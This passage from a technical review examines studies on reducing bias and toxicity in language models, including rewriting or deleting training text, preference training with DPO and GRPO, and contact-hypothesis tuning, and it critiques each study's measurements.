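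The researchers then fine-tuned four models on just 640 rewritten texts. They tested the models by prompting them with statements about minority groups and generating 25 continuations per prompt. The table shows the share of prompts for which a classifier rated at least one continuation as toxic.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | After, rewrites by prompt alone | After, rewrites by the full method |
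|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 54% | 48% | 18% |
| LLaMA2-7B | 59% | 25% | 16% |
| OPT-6.7B | 79% | 19% | 16% |
| Falcon-7B | 59% | 18% | 13% |

(The paper's abstract gives GPT2-XL's starting figure as 42%, but that is the result of the best competing methods.)

For GPT2-XL, rewriting by prompt alone achieved little, much as in the pre-training experiment. That result comes from a run with fewer versions per text, but penalising the hateful tokens under the same conditions lowered GPT2-XL's figure to between 26% and 28%. In the three larger models, most of the improvement came from the prompt alone. The effect also carried over to prompts about people with disabilities, whom the researchers had left out of the rewritten texts. With the full method, GPT2-XL's figure for these prompts fell from 40% to 19%, and LLaMA2-7B's from 55% to 18%.

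These effects are large, but the measure probably exaggerates them. The classifier that scored the continuations had also helped to choose the rewrites. In addition, the fine-tuned models had become more repetitive. A measure of the variety of three-word sequences across the 25 continuations fell from 0.46 to 0.22 for GPT2-XL, and by between 40% and 55% for the others. Repetition by itself lowers the chance that at least one continuation is toxic. If each of 25 independent continuations has a 3% chance of being toxic, at least one will be toxic 53% of the time, compared with close to 3% if all 25 are near-copies of each other. Average toxicity would avoid this problem, but both of the paper's main toxicity measures depend on the worst of the 25.

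LLaMA2-7B's text also became less fluent, with perplexity rising from 7.5 to 18.4, while the model's score on a general knowledge test fell only from 40.9% to 38.6%. The experiment had no control model fine-tuned on 640 ordinary, harmless texts. In the experiments by Görge and colleagues, fine-tuning on unedited text explained much of an apparent reduction in gender bias, and something similar could have happened here.

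Jiang and colleagues also trained a model on rewritten text, but measured what it had learned. Rewriting lowered the average toxicity score of the 4chan messages from 0.19 to 0.13, slightly below the 0.14 of conversations invented by Gemini. A smaller Gemini model fine-tuned on the rewritten messages correctly answered 92% of questions about facts from the originals, more than it could before. It also wrote more like a forum user. When asked to spot machine-written replies, Gemini Pro 1.5 missed 31% of the fine-tuned model's, compared with 4% before the fine-tuning. The experiment shows that rewriting preserves useful content, but the main text doesn't report how toxic the fine-tuned model's own writing was.

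Neither study measures the gap between one ethnic or religious group and another. Shao and colleagues report results for prompts about people with disabilities separately, but combine gender, sexual orientation, race and religion into a single figure. That figure could fall sharply even if the gap between two religions, for example, stayed the same or widened.

### When deletion works better than rewriting

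Sheng and Uthus preferred rewriting to deletion. The pre-training experiment supports that preference on performance, which rose slightly after rewriting and fell slightly after deletion, but deletion did better on bias.

Rewriting reduces the share of negative sentences more than deletion does only if the success rate is high. In the earlier example corpus, deleting half the negative sentences leaves 150 out of 850 for group A (17.6%) and 50 out of 950 for group B (5.3%). Rewriting them instead gives 15% and 5% if every rewrite works. If only 60% work, the shares are 21% and 7%, which are both higher than with deletion, and the gap between the groups is also wider.

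More generally, let *p* be a group's original share of negative sentences and *q* the share of those sentences that the developer edits. Rewriting leaves a lower negative share than deletion only if the success rate of the rewrites is above

(1 − *p*) / (1 − *qp*)

When *q* is one half, this is 82% for A and 95% for B. If the developer edits every negative sentence, deletion leaves none, so rewriting can at best match it. Few of the systems tested so far would reach these rates on text about groups. In the study by Sen and colleagues, for example, ChatGPT changed the label of hate-speech examples only 58% of the time.

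The calculation leaves out how deletion changes the amount of text about each group. In the example, A loses 15% of its sentences and B loses 5%, so the group with the worse coverage also ends up with less of it. This loss could explain part of the fall in bias that Trhlik and colleagues measured. Abusive sentences often name a group, so deleting them removes many mentions. A model trained on little text about a group may show no firm preference between two sentences about it, which would move its score towards 50%. The control does not rule this out, because it deletes harmless sentences at random, and these probably name groups less often than toxic ones. A stricter control would delete harmless sentences that mention groups as often as the toxic ones do.

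Removing text can also remove information that did not need to go. Jiang and colleagues showed this in a privacy experiment with invented companies whose current chief executives were public and whose next ones were secret. They fine-tuned small models on three versions of the company descriptions.

| Training text | Public questions answered correctly | Secret questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
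| Unedited | 32% | 26% |
| Names blanked out by automatic detectors | 0% | 0% |
| Rewritten by a language model | 25% | 0% |

The detectors treated every name alike, while the language model could use context to select which names to remove. Rewriting a toxic sentence that contains both a fact and an insult may also require context to decide what to remove.

Deleting toxic text takes less computation than rewriting it. Jiang and colleagues estimate that rewriting an entire corpus can take up to about a third of the computation needed to train a model on it. The difference is smaller if a lightweight classifier first picks out the few per cent of sentences that need rewriting. A developer could also combine the two methods by rewriting each flagged sentence, checking the result, and deleting only the sentences whose rewrites fail.

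### Whether the editing has to come before pre-training

Pre-training is by far the most expensive stage to repeat, so it matters whether edited text would work as well in a later stage of training. Yahia and colleagues studied more than 780 checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training) and concluded that effective debiasing has to start during pre-training. In OLMo 2 1B, a small open model, most of the rise in stereotype scores happened in the first 6.8% of pre-training, and the scores then stayed largely stable, including through instruction tuning and preference training.

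The early rise seems to come from how often words appear near each other in the training data. The researchers counted this for the words in each test sentence, using samples of that data. Very early in pre-training, the model began to favour the stereotyped sentence more often when its words were more strongly associated in the corpus, and it kept doing so afterwards. Trhlik and colleagues saw the same early rise and plateau in their small model.

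But a model may still be able to change after a plateau. The mixture of text stays much the same for most of pre-training, so it does little to change associations the model has already learned. The later stages use different text, but their developers did not design it to contradict stereotypes. Yahia and colleagues observed the effect of ordinary training on bias, so their results don't show what a deliberate correction would do.

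Deliberate corrections have some effect on finished models. Trhlik and colleagues continued training BERT and two of the small models on ten million words of Wikipedia in which mentions of demographic groups had been swapped. Bias fell in all three models, but performance fell somewhat too. Shao and colleagues used 640 texts to change what four finished models wrote. These results may not conflict with the stable stereotype scores, because a model can stop writing something while still rating it as probable. Yahia and colleagues tried a question-answering test to get closer to what the models write, but early checkpoints often failed to give a valid answer, and the smaller models tended to pick the same answer letter whatever the question.

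Changing the data before pre-training also does not guarantee a less biased model. Yahia and colleagues compared 25 models that differed only in their pre-training data. Leaving out Reddit brought the gender scores closer to 50% on both tests, but moved the race scores on the two tests in opposite directions. Keeping only the 10% of documents that a quality filter rated highest raised the CrowS-Pairs score by 3.7 points for one corpus and lowered it by 1.9 for another. These mixed results are unsurprising because none of the filters was designed to remove stereotypes, but they suggest that generally "cleaner" data is not necessarily less biased.

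A direct test would require training one model on the rewritten sentences from the beginning and another on the same sentences at the end. Trhlik and colleagues came close with their group swaps, which reduced bias at both stages, but they used the small model's own corpus at one stage and Wikipedia at the other.

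## Training on favourable and unfavourable completions about groups

A developer who cannot repeat pre-training can still adjust a finished model with preference training. Each training example has a prompt, a preferred completion and a rejected one. Training makes the preferred completion more probable relative to the rejected one. Sentiment flips can also supply these pairs, with a completion that insults a group as the rejected one and its rewrite as the preferred one.

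### The loss and its likeness to the poetry study's

*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced a popular version, known as DPO. For a prompt *x*, a preferred completion *y*₊ and a rejected completion *y*₋, the loss is

−log σ( β [ log (π(*y*₊ | *x*) / π₀(*y*₊ | *x*)) − log (π(*y*₋ | *x*) / π₀(*y*₋ | *x*)) ] )

Here π is the probability from the model being trained, and π₀ is the probability from a frozen copy made before training. The function σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e^−*z*) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. A larger β keeps the model closer to the frozen copy.

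Only the relative change in the two completions' probabilities matters. The bracket equals log 4 if the preferred completion becomes twice as probable and the rejected one half as probable, but also if the preferred completion falls to half its old probability and the rejected one to an eighth. A model can therefore lower the loss while writing both completions less often, and the formula does not determine what it writes instead.

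One experiment in the DPO paper trained a model to continue film reviews more positively, using a sentiment classifier to choose the preferred completions. This raises the sentiment of text about films rather than people.

The loss that Sheng and Uthus used for ranking verses has the same form. If the right verse *y*₊ had only one competitor, *y*₋, its probability would be

e^S(*x*, *y*₊) / (e^S(*x*, *y*₊) + e^S(*x*, *y*₋)) = σ( S(*x*, *y*₊) − S(*x*, *y*₋) )

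The negative logarithm of this is the DPO loss with the ranking score S in place of β log(π/π₀). In practice the right verse was ranked against about a hundred others, and training used no frozen copy of the model to stay close to. The poetry loss also only reorders existing verses, whereas DPO changes what a model writes. The poetry study made each right answer by rewriting the wrong one, so the two were meant to share their content, which the main preference datasets about bias don't require.

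### BiasDPO's hand-written pairs

In *BiasDPO*, Allam (2024) assembled about 1,100 prompts on gender, race and religion, each with a biased and an unbiased completion. Allam wrote the early ones by hand and used GPT-4 to add more.

Few of the printed examples resemble a sentiment flip. For a prompt asking for the qualities of a moral person, the preferred completion lists honesty and compassion, while the rejected one says that such a person follows Christian values and goes to church. Neither completion is negative about anyone. In all three pairs Allam prints from the dataset, the preferred completion omits the group that the rejected one names. These pairs therefore give a model no example of what else to write about the group. Replacing "Females" with "AI" in sexist sentences had the same problem.

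The trained model did not always avoid mentioning groups, however. Allam asked Phi-2, a Microsoft model with 2.7 billion parameters, whether Asian men or African women are generally better at mathematics. Before the training it chose Asian men, and afterwards it answered that both can excel.

Accuracy on BBQ, a multiple-choice test about people in short scenes, rose from 50% to 65%, but Allam had picked the training settings by their BBQ score, so the gain is somewhat inflated. The improvement was much smaller in open-ended text, where average toxicity on BOLD fell from 0.020 to 0.018. Toxicity rose by 14% for prompts about race and by 31% for prompts about religion, two of the three topics on which the pairs were meant to reduce bias.

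### BiasGRPO's larger dataset

Reddy, Yang and Zhai (2026), in *BiasGRPO*, expanded the data to 20,999 prompts. Three commercial language models wrote most of the new material.

| Source | Prompts | Example prompt | Favourable completion | Unfavourable completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiasDPO, extended to 11 kinds of bias | 10,000 | Why do some communities have better internet access? | Providers overlook areas that earn them less | Less educated communities don't ask for it |
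| Openings of online comments | 10,000 | "Because women are ignored. Period." | Calls this a generalisation | Agrees, in broken English |
| UnQover, a set of unanswerable questions | 999 | Which of two women, one White and one Black, yelled a lot? | "Can't be determined" | "White" |

The internet example is close to a true counterfactual, because both completions answer the question and differ mainly in who gets the blame. The comment about women is harder to defend, because the favourable completion disputes a complaint made on women's behalf and the unfavourable one supports it. This pair teaches politeness more than regard for women. The instructions for completing comments also allowed unfavourable completions to be ungrammatical, whereas in the poetry study the right answers had the broken grammar. A model could therefore separate many of the comment pairs by grammar alone.

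Reddy and colleagues used the pairs only for a comparison model, which they trained with a variant of DPO that aims for a fixed difference between the completions. For their main experiment they used GRPO, a training method that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek had introduced, which needs only the prompts and a way to score completions. The model writes four completions for each prompt, and a small reward model scores them from 0 (most biased) to 1 (least biased). GRPO then converts each reward *r* into

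advantage = (*r* − average of the four) / standard deviation of the four

and makes completions with a positive advantage more probable. Suppose the rewards are 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.6. The advantages are −1, −0.3, −0.3 and 1.7, so the model learns from the least biased attempt even if all four are poor.

To build the reward model, the researchers took 2,930 sentences from three bias tests and arranged them in 9,000 sets of four. Language models picked the most and least biased sentence in each set, and a ranking method turned these choices into scores. A sentence about a chess player's strategy scored 0.96, while one claiming that Arabs are always violent to strangers scored 0. One of the sources was BBQ, which the researchers also used to evaluate the result.

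### Less toxic text, but little progress on stereotyped answers

The table gives the results for Phi-2. The last column is for an older reward model, trained on human judgements of stereotypes, used in place of the new one.

| Measure | Before | DPO | GRPO, new reward | GRPO, older reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity on BOLD, all prompts | 0.0293 | 0.0222 | 0.0140 | 0.0219 |
| Race | 0.0116 | 0.0100 | 0.0078 | 0.0088 |
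| Gender | 0.0060 | 0.0074 | 0.0049 | 0.0052 |
| Religion | 0.0703 | 0.0491 | 0.0295 | 0.0516 |
| Toxicity on general web prompts | 0.0282 | 0.0234 | 0.0198 | 0.0223 |
| BBQ, questions with too little information | 27.5% | 28.2% | 31.2% | 31.0% |
| TruthfulQA, common misconceptions | 38.4% | 39.4% | 39.4% | 40.6% |

GRPO with the new reward halved toxicity in open-ended text about groups, twice the reduction that DPO achieved. This large reduction apparently required both GRPO and the new reward, although Reddy and colleagues credit GRPO itself. With the older reward, GRPO did about as well as DPO on BOLD. With the new reward, a version of DPO in which the model writes its own completions during training left BOLD toxicity almost unchanged, at 0.0290. Comparing more completions per prompt also helped GRPO, and with eight, BOLD toxicity fell to 0.0124.

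The BBQ results are less impressive than they look, because even after training, the main GRPO model chose "can't be determined" less often than random guessing would. Each question has three possible answers, so guessing would give that answer about 33% of the time. With eight completions per prompt, the model reached 37.8%. When the team repeated the experiment on Llama 3.2 3B, GRPO reduced BOLD toxicity by about a quarter, but BBQ accuracy fell from 48.7% to 47.2%. Reddy and colleagues suspect that 999 UnQover questions were too few for Llama to learn from.

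Phi-2's TruthfulQA score rose slightly, so they found no sign that it had lost general knowledge. But TruthfulQA is a narrow check, and the Llama models all scored exactly 95.5% on it regardless of training, which suggests a problem with the test set-up rather than perfectly preserved knowledge.

A more likely drawback is that responses become less relevant to the prompt. One prompt contained the claim that there was a jihadist in the White House, and the GRPO model continued with a remark about a friend who used to be in the US Army. Another prompt was an instruction to fill a blank with "he" or "she", and the model wrote "the activist". Reddy and colleagues consider both responses desirable, but they did not measure how often the model changed the subject. A model can easily get a good bias score that way, as the DeepMind model did when it stopped writing about sheriffs.

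### Why scoring completions separately misses the gap

The BOLD figures combine all religions into one number and all races into another, so they show changes in the overall level but not in the gaps between individual religions or races. GRPO does not reward closing those gaps, because it subtracts each prompt's average reward. Suppose the four completions about one group have the rewards given above, and those about another group score 0.4, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.8. Each completion about the second group scores higher than its counterpart, but the advantages are identical.

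Demir and colleagues make this criticism of GRPO, and point out that BiasDPO and BiasGRPO both judge a completion without looking at the one for the other group. One of their own methods adds a penalty of

½ (μ − μ′)²

where μ and μ′ are the average rewards for answers to two prompts that differ only in race or gender. The version that worked best swaps the group words before comparing the rewards. These penalties target the gap directly, but they only slowed its growth during reinforcement learning. None of the models ended up treating the groups as evenly as the starting model, which had trained on text without any people in it and was not very helpful.

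Short-answer tests can miss problems that appear in open-ended responses. In the same experiments, one method trained the model to assign similar probabilities to each next word whichever group the prompt named. The trained model did well when it had to pick an answer, but much worse in open-ended responses, where it added short remarks about the person's race or gender.

The evidence for the method with the most carefully matched pairs also comes mainly from short answers. In *C2PO*, Feng, An and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write sound reasoning for a question, then rewrite it to include a stereotype, for instance by assuming that the doctor is male. Both versions answer the same question and are meant to differ only in the stereotype, so these pairs come closer to a true counterfactual than most of BiasGRPO's. The new loss also pushes the completions apart until they reach a set margin.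 A 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model trained this way scored 97.5% on BBQ, against 50.4% with DPO, but some of the training questions came from BBQ. On WinoBias, which supplied no training questions, it scored 49.6%, against 50.7% with DPO.

### Simulated contact between groups

The contact hypothesis, from social psychology, holds that contact between groups reduces prejudice under conditions such as equal status and shared goals. Raj, Mukherjee and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking Bias, Building Bridges*, used it to build 108,000 sets of prompts covering nearly 600 descriptions of people. Each set contains the same question three times. For example, "Should I collaborate with deaf students on a project?" appears once by itself, once after a sentence in which the speaker admires deaf classmates' dedication, and once after a sentence in which the speaker finds them distracting.

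The sentences about admiration and distraction are nearly a sentiment flip, since the group stays the same and the attitude changes, but the flip is in the prompt. The researchers trained the model to give the same answer in all three cases, saying yes to a friendly action such as collaborating and no to a hostile one such as avoiding someone. They used ordinary instruction tuning, which shows the model the desired answer but no rejected one.

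Before training, a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model gave the "biased" answer to 27% of the plain "should I" questions. Positive contact lowered this to 19% and negative contact raised it to 38%. The next table shows the results of training the model on one form of question and testing it on another.

| Trained on | Tested on | No contact | Positive contact | Negative contact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
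| Should I? | Likely or unlikely? | 50% → 5% | 46% → 7% | 50% → 25% |
| Should I? | Mostly or rarely? | 47% → 18% | 49% → 50% | 49% → 50% |
| Likely or unlikely? | Should I? | 28% → 2% | 19% → 2% | 38% → 2% |
| Likely or unlikely? | Mostly or rarely? | 47% → 24% | 49% → 49% | 49% → 50% |
| Mostly or rarely? | Should I? | 28% → 3% | 19% → 2% | 38% → 14% |
| Mostly or rarely? | Likely or unlikely? | 50% → 7% | 46% → 23% | 50% → 26% |

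Many of these very large reductions may have little to do with prejudice. Half of the questions concern friendly actions and half hostile ones, so a model that always answers "likely" scores 50%. The starting figures near 50% probably come from models that gave that answer almost every time. A trained model can reach 0% by using only the verb, because the right answer never depends on the group. Training on some kinds of group also reduced biased answers about others, as would be expected if the model had learned a rule about verbs.

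If the model answers yes to working with every group, the gap between groups closes for the same reason as when a corpus has no negative sentences left. But this holds only for questions in that format. Raj and colleagues restricted the model to one-word choices and did not examine what it writes about deaf students in a full paragraph. The desired answer can also ignore relevant information. In one negative prompt, the speaker felt uncomfortable with certain doctors and asks whether to recommend them to the family, and the desired answer is yes.

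The improvement was smaller on questions in a different format. BBQ accuracy rose from 36% to between 39% and 44%, depending on the training data. Accuracy on questions about disability fell in all eight versions, including those trained on prompts about disabled people. The training did not obviously damage other abilities. Two annotators compared answers to 100 questions about films and found those given after training about as fluent as those given before, and more often relevant.

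### An earlier attempt to remove stereotypes from BERT

Ungless, Rafferty and colleagues (2022) also borrowed from social psychology in *A Robust Bias Mitigation Procedure Based on the Stereotype Content Model*. The Stereotype Content Model holds that people judge groups by how warm and how competent they seem. The researchers fine-tuned BERT on Reddit sentences so that its internal representations of people's names were no longer associated with words for warmth, coldness, competence or incompetence. A second term in the loss kept the representations close to the original ones. The training sentences were ordinary comments, not paired favourable and unfavourable versions of the same text.

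Unlike BiasDPO and BiasGRPO, this study measured a gap directly, using an effect size that compares how strongly two sets of names are associated with warmth or competence. For European American and African American names, the difference in warmth went from 0.77 to −0.12 and the difference in competence from 0.67 to −0.18, and neither remaining difference was statistically significant. The test names were not used in training. Associations with pleasant and unpleasant words also weakened, from 0.47 to 0.16, although the training had not targeted them. Performance changed little on four of five language tasks and rose on the fifth, where BERT had scored poorly.

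The researchers did not test any generated text. They caution that measurements of a model's internal associations do not always match the bias that appears when people use the model.
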